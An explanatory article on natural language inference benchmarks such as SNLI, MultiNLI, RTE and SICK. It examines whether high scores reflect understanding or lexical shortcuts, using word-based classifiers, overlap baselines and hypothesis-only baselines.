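# Do natural language inference benchmarks test understanding, or can they be solved with lexical shortcuts?

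## What is natural language inference, and why was it used to test understanding?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of taking one sentence, the premise, as true and judging how it bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment, or RTE. Since 2005, researchers have published collections of these sentence pairs with correct answers, and for some years a system's score on them was a popular measure of how well it understood language. However, a program can also get many of the answers right by spotting particular words.

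Most of these benchmarks use the three labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and printed the instructions they gave to the people who wrote it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premise in their example is "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis | Given the premise, the hypothesis |
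|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | is true |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | may be true |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | is false |

The second hypothesis could be true or false, since the dogs might not be puppies and there might not be a stick. The third is false because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once, as explained in the instructions.

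### Whose judgement the labels record

The labels record what a human reader would conclude, even though they sound like terms from logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) explain the difference in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, whatever the adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. Most readers who hear that some students managed to pass an exam conclude that others did not, although neither form nor meaning guarantees it. An NLI dataset can contain all three kinds of inference because its labels reflect what typical annotators think follows. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy" and warn that a model could score well by copying common reasoning errors.

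Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, who organised the first RTE challenge, deliberately counted very probable inferences as entailments. They wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that one text entails another if people would typically infer the second from the first. One of their texts reports that a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as true, although he could in theory have been badly wounded and died the following year.

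Datasets differ in how likely a hypothesis must be, given the premise, to count as entailed. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a new set of Hebrew pairs, where a hypothesis is neutral if it adds a detail the premise leaves unstated, however likely that detail sounds.

Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) point out in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral do not fit classical propositional logic. In that logic, "if a then b" is false only when a is true and b is false. Suppose entailment means "if a then b" and contradiction means "if a then not b". A neutral pair would have to make both statements false, so b would have to be both true and false, and no pair could ever be neutral. Blanck and colleagues instead define the labels by considering possible situations. A premise entails a hypothesis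 that is true in every situation where the premise is true, and contradicts one that is true in none of them. The pair is neutral if the hypothesis is true in some of those situations and false in others. The premise must also be true in at least one situation, which is more or less guaranteed when it is a caption of a real photograph.

According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), the neutral label covers both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs in which the hypothesis is merely more specific than the premise, and annotators agree on it less often than on entailment or contradiction.

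### From RTE to MultiNLI

The 2005 challenge grew out of practical needs. A question-answering program has to recognise that a text about a visit to Peugeot's car factory supports the answer "Peugeot manufactures cars". A program that summarises several news stories has to detect when one sentence follows from another, so that it can leave that sentence out. The organisers hoped that a single task could capture what all such programs need. Their dataset had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half labelled true and half false. Most entries got between 50% and 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. The challenges adopted the three-way division in 2008, although a small test suite called FraCaS had used one in 1996.

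Bowman and colleagues put the RTE sets at fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network from scratch. SNLI, with 570,152 pairs, was about a hundred times larger than any comparable resource, but its subject matter was narrow because nearly all its premises describe photographs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman responded with MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (draft 2017, published 2018). MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Its language is also more varied. For example, modal verbs such as "should" occur in 28% of its development pairs, compared with under 1% of SNLI's.

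MultiNLI then became part of GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests, and the makers of influential models such as BERT and T5 cited NLI scores as evidence of progress. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), this practice faded once large language models arrived. Among the major releases the paper surveyed, only GPT-3's included an NLI benchmark score.

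The argument for using natural language inference to test understanding starts from a common view in linguistics, that the meaning of a sentence determines what one can infer from it. Someone who accepts that two dogs are running through a field, but doubts that there are animals outdoors, has presumably failed to understand one of the two sentences. Bowman and colleagues go further and claim that nearly all questions about meaning in language reduce to questions of entailment and contradiction in context.

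Williams and colleagues also give a practical reason for using NLI. Translation and question answering require understanding too, but they also require other difficult things, such as producing a well-formed output or finding the right item in memory, so failures are hard to interpret. In NLI the output is one of three labels. Williams and colleagues therefore place the difficulty entirely in working out what the sentences mean, which can involve quantifiers, tense, ambiguity, belief, and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote a stronger claim by Goldberg, that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

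### How people wrote and checked SNLI

The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowdworkers had written for some 30,000 photographs. (About 4,000 pairs from a pilot study used captions from another source.) Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, so the three labels were nearly equally common.

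Using photographs addressed an old problem, which was that annotators often couldn't tell whether two sentences described the same event. Suppose the sentences are "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic." They contradict each other if they are about the same boat, but otherwise the pair is neutral, and the annotator can't tell from the text which reading is right. When both sentences are captions for one photo, the annotator can usually assume that they describe the same dog or boat.

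The procedure also had a drawback, because workers knew the label before writing the sentence. A program can predict many of the labels from these sentences without seeing the premise. The example with the dogs, which every worker saw while writing, also influenced what they wrote.

Bowman and colleagues asked four more annotators to label each of 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus. They drew these annotators mostly from a closed group of about 30 trusted workers, after finding some random guessing in an early batch. With the author's own label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and the majority overruled the author on 6.8%. Another 2.0% had no majority, and the researchers excluded these from their experiments. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, at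 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

MultiNLI was built in much the same way by 387 workers, with almost identical results (58.2% unanimous, 1.8% without a majority). Workers checked every development and test pair in both corpora, but over 90% of SNLI's training pairs have only the label of the person who wrote them.

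An individual SNLI annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's vote helped decide the gold label, but it roughly indicates how well a human would score. A model that scored far higher would probably be predicting the habits of these particular annotators.

### What a score means, and two ways of getting one

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which a system's answer matches the gold label. It is usually compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy a system would get by ignoring the sentences and always giving the most frequent label. This baseline was 50% in the first RTE challenge and is 34.3% on SNLI. On MultiNLI it is 36.5% for the test set from genres that also appear in the training data and 35.6% for the test set from new genres. The baseline depends on the labels as well as the sentences. Merging neutral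 and contradiction into a single label, "not entailed", raises SNLI's baseline to 66%. A score of 70% is about double the baseline with three labels but only four points above it with two.

Systems also differ in how they are prepared for the test. A fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, first learns general patterns from a large body of text, then trains on the benchmark's own training set, which for MultiNLI contains 392,702 labelled pairs. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), the encoders went through the training data three times, adjusting their weights to make the right label more probable. An encoder therefore has ample opportunity to learn how these particular workers wrote their hypotheses, along with whatever it learns about inference.

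A prompted language model is normally used without that training. It receives the two sentences with an instruction to answer in one word (entailment, neutral or contradiction), and researchers can take whichever of the three words the model gives the highest probability as its answer. They may also put a few solved examples in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues found that base models from the Llama and Mistral families did poorly on four of five NLI benchmarks without examples, and much better with one example.

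Fine-tuned and prompted models can get nearly the same score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report 87.8% on MultiNLI for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, an open language model that they prompted without examples. GPT-4o reached 81.5%. A prompted model has had less chance to learn the dataset's quirks, although the web text it learned from may include some of the benchmark.

### From a score to understanding

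The argument that a high score shows understanding is roughly that a system can label a pair correctly only by working out whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, which requires grasping what both sentences mean. By this reasoning, a system that labels most pairs correctly grasps what most of the sentences mean.

The argument depends mostly on the first of these claims, which is about the dataset. The claim may be true of inference in general and still be false for a particular set of sentence pairs, if there is an easier way to get the answers for those pairs. So the argument also requires that no method that skips the inference can reach the same score. Researchers can test this without examining the system whose score is in question. They build a program that cannot do the inference, for example by withholding part of the input, and measure its score.

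Poliak and colleagues proposed a minimal version of the condition, that the answer should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. SNLI does badly by this standard, since their classifier reached 69.0% accuracy on it using only the hypotheses.

Some reliance on individual words is legitimate, however, because knowing what words mean is part of understanding a language. To get from dogs in a field to animals outdoors, a reader has to know that a dog is an animal and that fields are outdoors. Another SNLI pair goes from a soccer game to men playing a sport, which requires knowing that soccer is a sport.

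When Bowman and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on just 100 SNLI examples, one of its strongest signs of entailment was "playing" in the premise together with "outside" in the hypothesis. This rule works because most scenes in the captions are outdoors. It reflects which photographs people had uploaded and captioned, and it would fail on a text about children playing in a living room. Poliak and colleagues similarly distinguish background knowledge about the world, which may be a legitimate part of understanding, from learned statistical irregularities in a dataset, which are much harder to defend. A fair first test of a word-based rule is therefore whether it would still hold for sentences from other sources.

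This test does not catch every shortcut, because a shortcut can also rely on a true fact about words. For example, a classifier might answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains "dog" and the hypothesis contains "animal". Dogs are animals, but "There are no dogs in the field" does not entail "There are no animals in the field", since there may be sheep. With "no" in both sentences, the entailment is reversed, so the sentence about animals entails the one about dogs. A reader who understands the sentences combines the fact that dogs are animals with the rest of what they say. The classifier's rule is a lexical shortcut because it goes straight from the words to a label without working out whether the hypothesis follows. This would lower its accuracy on SNLI only slightly, because only about 5% of the development pairs contain a negation.

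## What does a classifier that sees only words and word pairs show about a benchmark?

When Bowman and colleagues published SNLI, they also tested a lexicalised classifier, a program that does little more than spot particular words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 78.2% of the sentence pairs in the test set, while the best neural network in the same paper scored 77.6%.

### How the classifier works

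The classifier converts a sentence pair into a long list of numbers, called features. In training, it learns weights that set how strongly each feature counts for or against each label. To label a new pair, it multiplies the features by these weights, adds up the results for each label and outputs the label with the highest total.

Three of the six kinds of feature are unlexicalised, so they measure how similar the sentences are without recording which words they contain:

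- The BLEU score, a measure from machine translation, reflects how many of the hypothesis's sequences of one to four words also occur in the premise.
- The length difference is the number of words in one sentence minus the number in the other.
- Word overlap is the number of words the sentences share, both as a count and as a percentage. The classifier computes it once for all words and once for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs only.

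The other three are lexicalised. Each of these features is 1 if a particular item is present and 0 if it is absent:

- Hypothesis unigrams and bigrams are the single words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis.
- A cross-unigram is a pair of words with the same part of speech, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis.
- A cross-bigram is a pair of two-word sequences, one from each sentence, whose second words have the same part of speech.

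A team proposed BLEU as a baseline at the first RTE challenge. Szymanski points out in *Recognizing Textual Entailment With a Modified BLEU Algorithm* that BLEU suits the task badly because it penalises short translations, and hypotheses are often short.

### The dog example by hand

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and its three hypotheses show what each kind of feature can contribute.

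| Hypothesis | Correct label | Shared words | Overlap | Length compared with premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | are | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 words shorter |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | are, running, a | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 word longer |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | are, a | 2 of 7 (29%) | equal |

A program that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment ranks these hypotheses wrongly, because the entailed one has the lowest overlap. Even if the program ignores words like "a" and "the", it still ranks the neutral hypothesis first. BLEU also scores the neutral hypothesis highest, because it is the only one that shares a two-word sequence ("are running") with the premise. The length difference is a little more useful, because a short hypothesis has less room for details that the premise doesn't support, though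 it can still be false.

The lexicalised features do better. "Dogs" and "animals" are both plural nouns, so they form a cross-unigram. If most training pairs with "dogs" in the premise and "animals" in the hypothesis are entailments, this feature gets a high weight for entailment. Similarly, "dogs" with "puppies" can indicate neutral, and "running" with "sitting" contradiction. With suitable weights, the classifier would label all three pairs correctly.

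The classifier would still miss the step from the field to "outdoors", because "field" is a noun and "outdoors" is an adverb, so the two don't form a cross-unigram. It can use "outdoors" in other ways, for example as a single word that tends to appear in entailed hypotheses regardless of the premise.

Cross-bigrams add a little context. The classifier can learn that "no" blocks the inference from "dogs" to "animals", because "no dogs" paired with "no animals" is a separate feature with its own weight. However, this works only when the two words are next to each other, which "no" and "dogs" are not in "no large dogs".

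### Scores and shared mistakes on SNLI

Bowman and colleagues removed features in stages and also trained three small neural networks. The networks start from word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. The simplest network adds up the vectors in each sentence, which discards word order. The other two, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, read the words in order, and the LSTM retains information better over long distances.

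| System | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlexicalised features only | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| All features except cross-bigrams | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| All features | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Summed word vectors | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Plain recurrent network | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| LSTM | 84.8% | 77.6% |

Overlap and length alone beat the majority baseline by about 16 points. Single words and cross-unigrams added another 21, and cross-bigrams almost 7 more. The LSTM beat the summed-vector model by only 2.3 points, even though it had access to word order. Its score fluctuated by up to half a point near the end of training, so it essentially tied with the classifier.

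The classifier with lexicalised features beat the unlexicalised version with only 100 training examples, and it was still improving when it had all 550,000 in SNLI. The LSTM was improving somewhat faster, and Bowman and colleagues suggested it might overtake the classifier on a larger dataset. The classifier also fitted its training data almost perfectly, which suggests that many of its weights reflect coincidences in particular examples.

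Two systems can get the same score by answering different questions correctly, so it's useful to look at their mistakes too. One premise describes a man in padded arm protection who "is being bitten by a German shepherd dog", and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog." All the models predicted "entailment". They also failed when the premise was "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis was "A soup bowl prepares a woman." In both cases the words match well but the roles are reversed. A third premise describes a girl throwing sand toward the ocean, and all the models labeled it as entailing that a girl can't stand the ocean.

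Other mistakes came from missing knowledge. The classifier and the LSTM both predicted "neutral" for a premise in which a race car driver leaps from a burning car and a hypothesis in which the driver escapes danger. These are selected examples, with no count of how often both models erred on the same pair. Still, they show that an LSTM had not reliably learned from SNLI to distinguish a man biting a dog from a dog biting a man, although it can in principle do so.

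### Word overlap in the RTE challenges

Concern about such baselines is older than SNLI. According to PASCAL's proceedings, the organisers of the 2005 challenge told annotators to avoid a high correlation between entailment and word overlap. The annotators overcorrected, so more of the pairs with very high overlap were false than true. Several teams noticed this pattern, and it affected how their systems worked.

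Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, later ran the same overlap baseline on all five datasets. The baseline counts the words the two texts share, ignoring very common ones such as "the". These are its scores on the two-way task, next to those of the competing teams.

| Challenge | Overlap baseline | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
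| RTE-1 | 55.4% | 56.2% | 70.0% |
| RTE-2 | 54.4% | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| RTE-3 | 62.4% | 61.8% | 80.0% |
| RTE-4 | 56.6% | 58.3% | 74.6% |
| RTE-5 | 57.5% | 61.5% | 73.5% |

In RTE-3, the baseline beat more than half of the teams, many of which had built elaborate systems. Word overlap was unusually informative in that dataset. On average, the premise contained 71% of the hypothesis's words when it entailed the hypothesis and 54% when it did not. In the test set of the first RTE challenge, these figures were 69% and 64%.

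The best teams were far ahead of the baseline every time, so the top RTE scores required more than counting shared words. The last two datasets also separated contradictions from other non-entailments, and word overlap can't distinguish contradiction from entailment. In the RTE-5 test set, contradictory hypotheses shared 79% of their words with the premise and entailed ones 77%. Overlap is high for contradictions too because two sentences usually have to be about the same things to contradict each other.

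MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, built a more refined overlap model as a first step towards a logic-based system. He found that it did surprisingly well on the RTE data for such a simple model, and attributed its limits to its failure to represent sentence structure.

### SICK, a dataset meant to defeat word-based methods

Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) tried to prevent lexical shortcuts when they built SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a benchmark meant to test composition, the way a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. As *SemEval-2014 Task 1* describes, they simplified captions of photos and videos and rewrote each in up to three ways. From "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" they produced a sentence with a similar meaning ("A sea turtle is hunting for food"), one with an opposing meaning ("A sea turtle is not hunting for fish"),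 and one with mostly the same words but a different meaning ("A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea"). They then combined the sentences into about 10,000 pairs.

The organisers' overlap baseline scored 56.2%, slightly below the 56.7% for always answering "neutral", but this low score reflected their baseline more than the dataset. Using nearly the same information, Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, got 65.0% on the development data. They trained a classifier on a single overlap feature, which ignored common words and treated different forms of a word as the same. Bestgen (2014), in *CECL*, proposed a stronger baseline that also takes into account how similar the words of the two sentences are, and reported that it beat several others by a wide margin.

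Lai and Hockenmaier also found a shortcut that the rewriting had created. The opposing sentences usually contained an added "not" or "no", so a program that only checked for a few negative words could identify 86.4% of the contradictions. A program that used overlap and a list of mutually exclusive words correctly labelled 82.6% of the entailments and 83.6% of the neutral pairs, but none of the contradictions. Their full system, with many more features, won with a test score of 84.5%. A system that did not attempt composition came third with 83.1%.

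Marelli and colleagues acknowledged that such features exploit regularities of SICK without helping a program understand sentences. They called the approach brittle because it would have failed if they had sometimes added negation to the sentences with rearranged words.

When Bowman and colleagues trained the SNLI classifier on SICK, it scored 77.8%, slightly above the median competition entry's 77.1%. Removing the cross-bigrams lowered its score by less than a point. The unlexicalised features alone reached 69.6%, compared with only 50.4% on SNLI, so similarity was much more informative in SICK than in SNLI, where particular words and word pairs mattered more. A control's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

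### What beating 78.2% shows

The classifier's score became a standard comparison for neural networks. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2015) wrote that most earlier entailment systems had done only slightly better than simple classifiers based on word pairs. Their LSTM read the hypothesis after the premise instead of encoding the two separately. It scored 80.9% on SNLI, which they reported as a gain of 2.7 points over the lexicalised classifier. They then added attention, which lets the network weight the premise words differently for each word of the hypothesis, and reached 83.5%.

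Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, raised this to 86.1% with a network that matches the hypothesis against the premise word by word. When they fed the matching step plain word vectors, without first running each sentence through an LSTM, they still got 85.3%. *Learning Structured Text Representations* (2017) still listed the 78.2% classifier in its results, next to its own model at 86.9%. The highest score in the table in the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* is 93.1%, from a RoBERTa-based model in 2021.

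A model that merely ties with the classifier gives no evidence that the benchmark requires anything beyond the classifier's features. The tie doesn't prove that the model uses those features, or that it has learned nothing else. After training on SNLI, the LSTM from Bowman and colleagues scored 80.8% on SICK with some further training there, compared with 71.3% for an LSTM trained on SICK alone. It had evidently learned something useful beyond SNLI, although its SNLI score gave no sign of an advantage over counting word pairs. (Without the further training it scored only 46.7% on SICK, worse than always answering "neutral".)

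A model that beats the classifier need not grasp how sentences work. It may have better information about rare words, or it may be better at picking up the habits of SNLI's writers. For example, the decomposable attention model from 2016, listed in the Stanford NLP Group's table, pairs each word with similar words in the other sentence, compares them, and adds up the results. Its basic form ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "a man bit a dog" from "a dog bit a man". That form scored 86.3%, about eight points above the lexicalised classifier. Words alone can therefore yield a higher score on SNLI than the 78.2% this fairly simple classifier achieved.

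One objection to this control is that it can use too much of the words' meaning. Some of the 78.2% reflects true relations between words, such as "dogs" with "animals", so it would be wrong to call the whole score cheating. Bowman and colleagues provide some evidence that knowing such relations helps. They tested an older entailment system on a two-way version of SNLI, where the majority baseline is 66%. Its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.0% when they added resources such as WordNet, a database of relations between words, along with some features of sentence structure.

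The objection is right about what the classifier can learn, and it narrows the conclusion. A high score shows that a benchmark mostly doesn't test composition, though it may test word meanings quite heavily. The score doesn't show how much of the classifier's success comes from word meanings. The classifier treats a weight for "dogs" with "animals", which reflects word meaning, the same as one for "playing" with "outside", which reflects only a quirk of the captions. Its features also include the hypothesis's own words, which are often enough to predict the label without the premise.

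### Selecting the pairs on which words mislead

If most of a test set can be solved from words alone, one remedy is to examine the sentence pairs that can't. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, used a word-based classifier to find them.

They first confirmed that strong models had the problem. They took SNLI premises and swapped the subject and object to make hypotheses, which would turn "A dog chases a cat" into "A cat chases a dog". Human raters judged 84% of a sample to be contradictions. Seven neural models answered "entailment" for at least 85% of these pairs, and none answered "contradiction" for more than 5.5%. In a second test they added the same adjective to different nouns in the two sentences, as in "a red car by a house" and "a car by a red house". Humans called 88% of these pairs neutral, while six of the seven models did so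 at most 9% of the time. (The HANS test set later examined this weakness with many more sentence patterns.)

Training on such examples helped only with the same kind of example. When its training data included swapped pairs, a model called ESIM got 99.1% of new swapped pairs right but only 6.5% of the adjective pairs. A model can therefore pass one of these tests by learning one narrow rule.

Ordinary accuracy on SNLI barely reflected whether ESIM could learn from word order. ESIM normally uses LSTMs to read each sentence in both directions before comparing the words of the two sentences. When Nie and colleagues replaced the LSTMs with layers that process each word separately, accuracy on SNLI's development set fell only from 88.2% to 82.4%. When they kept the LSTMs but shuffled the words of every training sentence, ESIM still scored 86.8%.

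They therefore looked for natural sentence pairs in the existing data that would reveal the difference. Their selecting classifier is stricter than the one published with SNLI. It has features for single words in the premise, single words in the hypothesis, and pairs of words across the two, restricted to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It has no bigrams, so it has no information about word order. If *v* is the list of features for a pair *x*, and *w*<sub>c</sub> is the list of weights for label *c*, the probability of that label is

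p(c | x) = exp(w<sub>c</sub> · v) / Σ<sub>c′</sub> exp(w<sub>c′</sub> · v),

where the sum runs over all three labels. The lexically-misleading score of a pair is the highest probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label. Suppose it gives contradiction 0.80, neutral 0.15 and entailment 0.05. If the correct label is entailment, the score is 0.80. If the correct label is contradiction, the score is only 0.15.

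Nie and colleagues kept the pairs with a score of at least 0.7. They reasoned that a classifier usually has low confidence when it lacks the relevant word knowledge, for example because a word is rare. A confident mistake therefore suggests that the classifier had this knowledge but that the words favoured the wrong label. In one selected pair, the reader has to recognise that "not standing" and "sitting" describe the same state, even though the word "not" and the contrast between "sitting" and "standing" both suggest a contradiction.

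The threshold left 999 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 development pairs. Raising it to 0.95 would have left 148. The table gives accuracy on the full development sets and on the misleading pairs. The MultiNLI development set is the one from the same genres as the training data.

| | SNLI, all | SNLI, misleading | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human estimate | 88.3% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
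| ESIM | 88.2% | 55.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| ESIM with syntax trees | 88.1% | 57.5% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| DIIN, which compares phrases | 88.1% | 57.2% | 78.7% | 54.1% |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8% | 45.5% | 73.7% | 41.1% |
| ESIM without LSTMs | 82.4% | 40.5% | 69.0% | 30.3% |
| Majority baseline | 33.8% | 43.3% | 35.5% | 35.2% |

ESIM appears to match an individual human annotator on SNLI as a whole, but it is 25 points behind on the misleading pairs. Word order also matters much more on those pairs, since removing the LSTMs lowers ESIM's score by about 15 points, compared with 6 on the whole benchmark, and leaves it below the majority baseline. The full ESIM scores well above that baseline, so it used some information about how words combine.

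Some of the drop comes from how the pairs were selected. Nie and colleagues chose pairs that a word-based classifier got wrong, so any model that shares some of its errors will do worse on them than on average. Incorrect gold labels are probably also more common in this subset, because a wrong label can cause a sensible answer to be counted as a confident mistake. The human estimate falls too, by almost 8 points on SNLI but only 2 on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets are small and noisy, and recommend using them to analyse models rather than to rank them.

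For the same reasons, small differences between models on these subsets mean little. Nie and colleagues take the results to show that syntax trees help with composition. But the version of ESIM with trees beats the ordinary one by only 2.2 points on the misleading SNLI pairs, a difference of about 22 pairs, and on MultiNLI the gap is 0.6 points.

The score can also show that a pair is easier than it looks. A linguist might use the premise "We can't not go to sleep" and the hypothesis "We have to go to sleep" to test double negation, since a reader has to work out that the two negatives cancel. But the pair's lexically-misleading score is only 0.24, because the classifier labelled it correctly from the individual words. A model could therefore label the pair correctly without being able to handle double negation.

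## How much of a benchmark can be solved without reading the premise?

Some of the lexicalised classifier's features compare the premise and the hypothesis, but others record only which words the hypothesis contains. To measure how well those words alone predict the label, researchers use a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that isn't given the premise.

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should have no reason to prefer any of the three labels, because the correct one depends on the premise. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." The pair is an entailment if the premise is "Two boys are swimming in the pool," neutral if the premise is about two girls playing basketball, and a contradiction if it is about two women swimming in the pool.

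The test has three steps:

1. Delete the premise from every pair in the training and test sets, but keep the labels.
2. Train a new classifier on the training hypotheses.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses and compare this with the majority baseline.

If predicting the labels requires the premise, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than always giving the most frequent label. A reliable gain over that baseline means that the hypotheses contain information about their labels.

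Tsuchiya used one of the simplest classifiers available, Naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs under each label. For a hypothesis with the words *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, it picks the label *y* with the highest value of

P(y) × P(x<sub>1</sub> | y) × … × P(x<sub>n</sub> | y).

Here P(y) is the label's share of the training pairs, and P(x<sub>i</sub> | y) is how common the word x<sub>i</sub> is in hypotheses with that label. Word order doesn't affect the score. A word like "sleeping", which is much more common in SNLI's contradictions than elsewhere, raises the score for contradiction.

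This classifier labelled 63.3% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, 29 points above the majority baseline. It correctly labelled 68% of the entailments, 61% of the neutral pairs and 61% of the contradictions, so the clues aren't confined to one label. On SICK it scored 56.7%, the same as the majority baseline, because it labelled all but 8 of the 4,927 test pairs "neutral".

### Why the classifier has to be trained again

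Hiding the premise only during testing, from a model trained on both sentences, would take less work. Tsuchiya also tried this, replacing every premise word with a symbol for an unknown word. On SNLI, one LSTM fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and another from 81.4% to 48.6%, both well below what Naive Bayes scored from the hypotheses alone.

Models trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs lose accuracy when the premises are removed from the test data, and stronger models lose more. In *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), BERT fell from 90.6% to 45.7% on SNLI, and RoBERTa fell from 91.9% to 45.3%. On MultiNLI, both fell below 38%, not far above guessing. But when other researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses alone, both reached about 72%.

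A model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs has never seen an example without a premise, so its answers can be more or less arbitrary when the premise is hidden. It may also have learned to compare the two sentences without using every clue in the hypothesis. Huang and Zhu interpret the low scores as a sign that BERT and RoBERTa are more robust to artifacts than two older models, which still got about 60% on SNLI without the premise. That may be partly right, but a model could rely heavily on the hypothesis when it has both sentences and still score poorly when the premise is removed. Hiding the premise at best tests the model, so measuring how much of the dataset can be solved from the hypothesis requires training a classifier on hypotheses alone.

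### SNLI and MultiNLI

Three groups independently published this result for SNLI in 2018, and Poliak and colleagues also credit an unpublished course project. Schwartz and colleagues had already found a similar shortcut in the Story Cloze task, where a program chooses the right ending for a four-sentence story. Their classifier had achieved the best score on the task by using the writing style of the endings and ignoring the story.

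In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, without giving it the premise. It used only single words and two-word sequences. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it was 53.9% for genres that also appear in the training data and 52.3% for new ones. Always choosing the most common label would give between 34% and 35.4%. Two other classifiers gave similar results, so the finding isn't specific to fastText.

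Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. This somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing already gets a third of the answers right. A classifier that recognised some labels and guessed the rest would need to recognise about half of the labels to score 67%, and about 31% to score 54%. These are still large shares for a task that is supposed to be impossible without the premise.

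### Ten datasets built in three ways

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. They adapted InferSent, a neural network that normally reads the premise and hypothesis separately and then compares them, so that it read only the hypothesis. They sorted the datasets by how the hypotheses came about:

- **Elicited:** people write a hypothesis for a given premise and label, as in SNLI and MultiNLI.
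- **Judged:** a program or a set of rules supplies the hypothesis, and people then label the pair. For ADD-1, researchers inserted or removed an adjective in the premise. SciTail's hypotheses are science exam questions rewritten as statements.
- **Recast:** a program converts a dataset made for some other task. The source of DPR asks what a pronoun refers to. From "People raise dogs because they are obedient", the program makes one hypothesis in which the dogs are obedient and one in which the people are.

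The table lists the datasets by size. The MultiNLI figures come from the development set for familiar genres, because the test labels were not public. The other figures come from test sets.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.4% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
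| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.3 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

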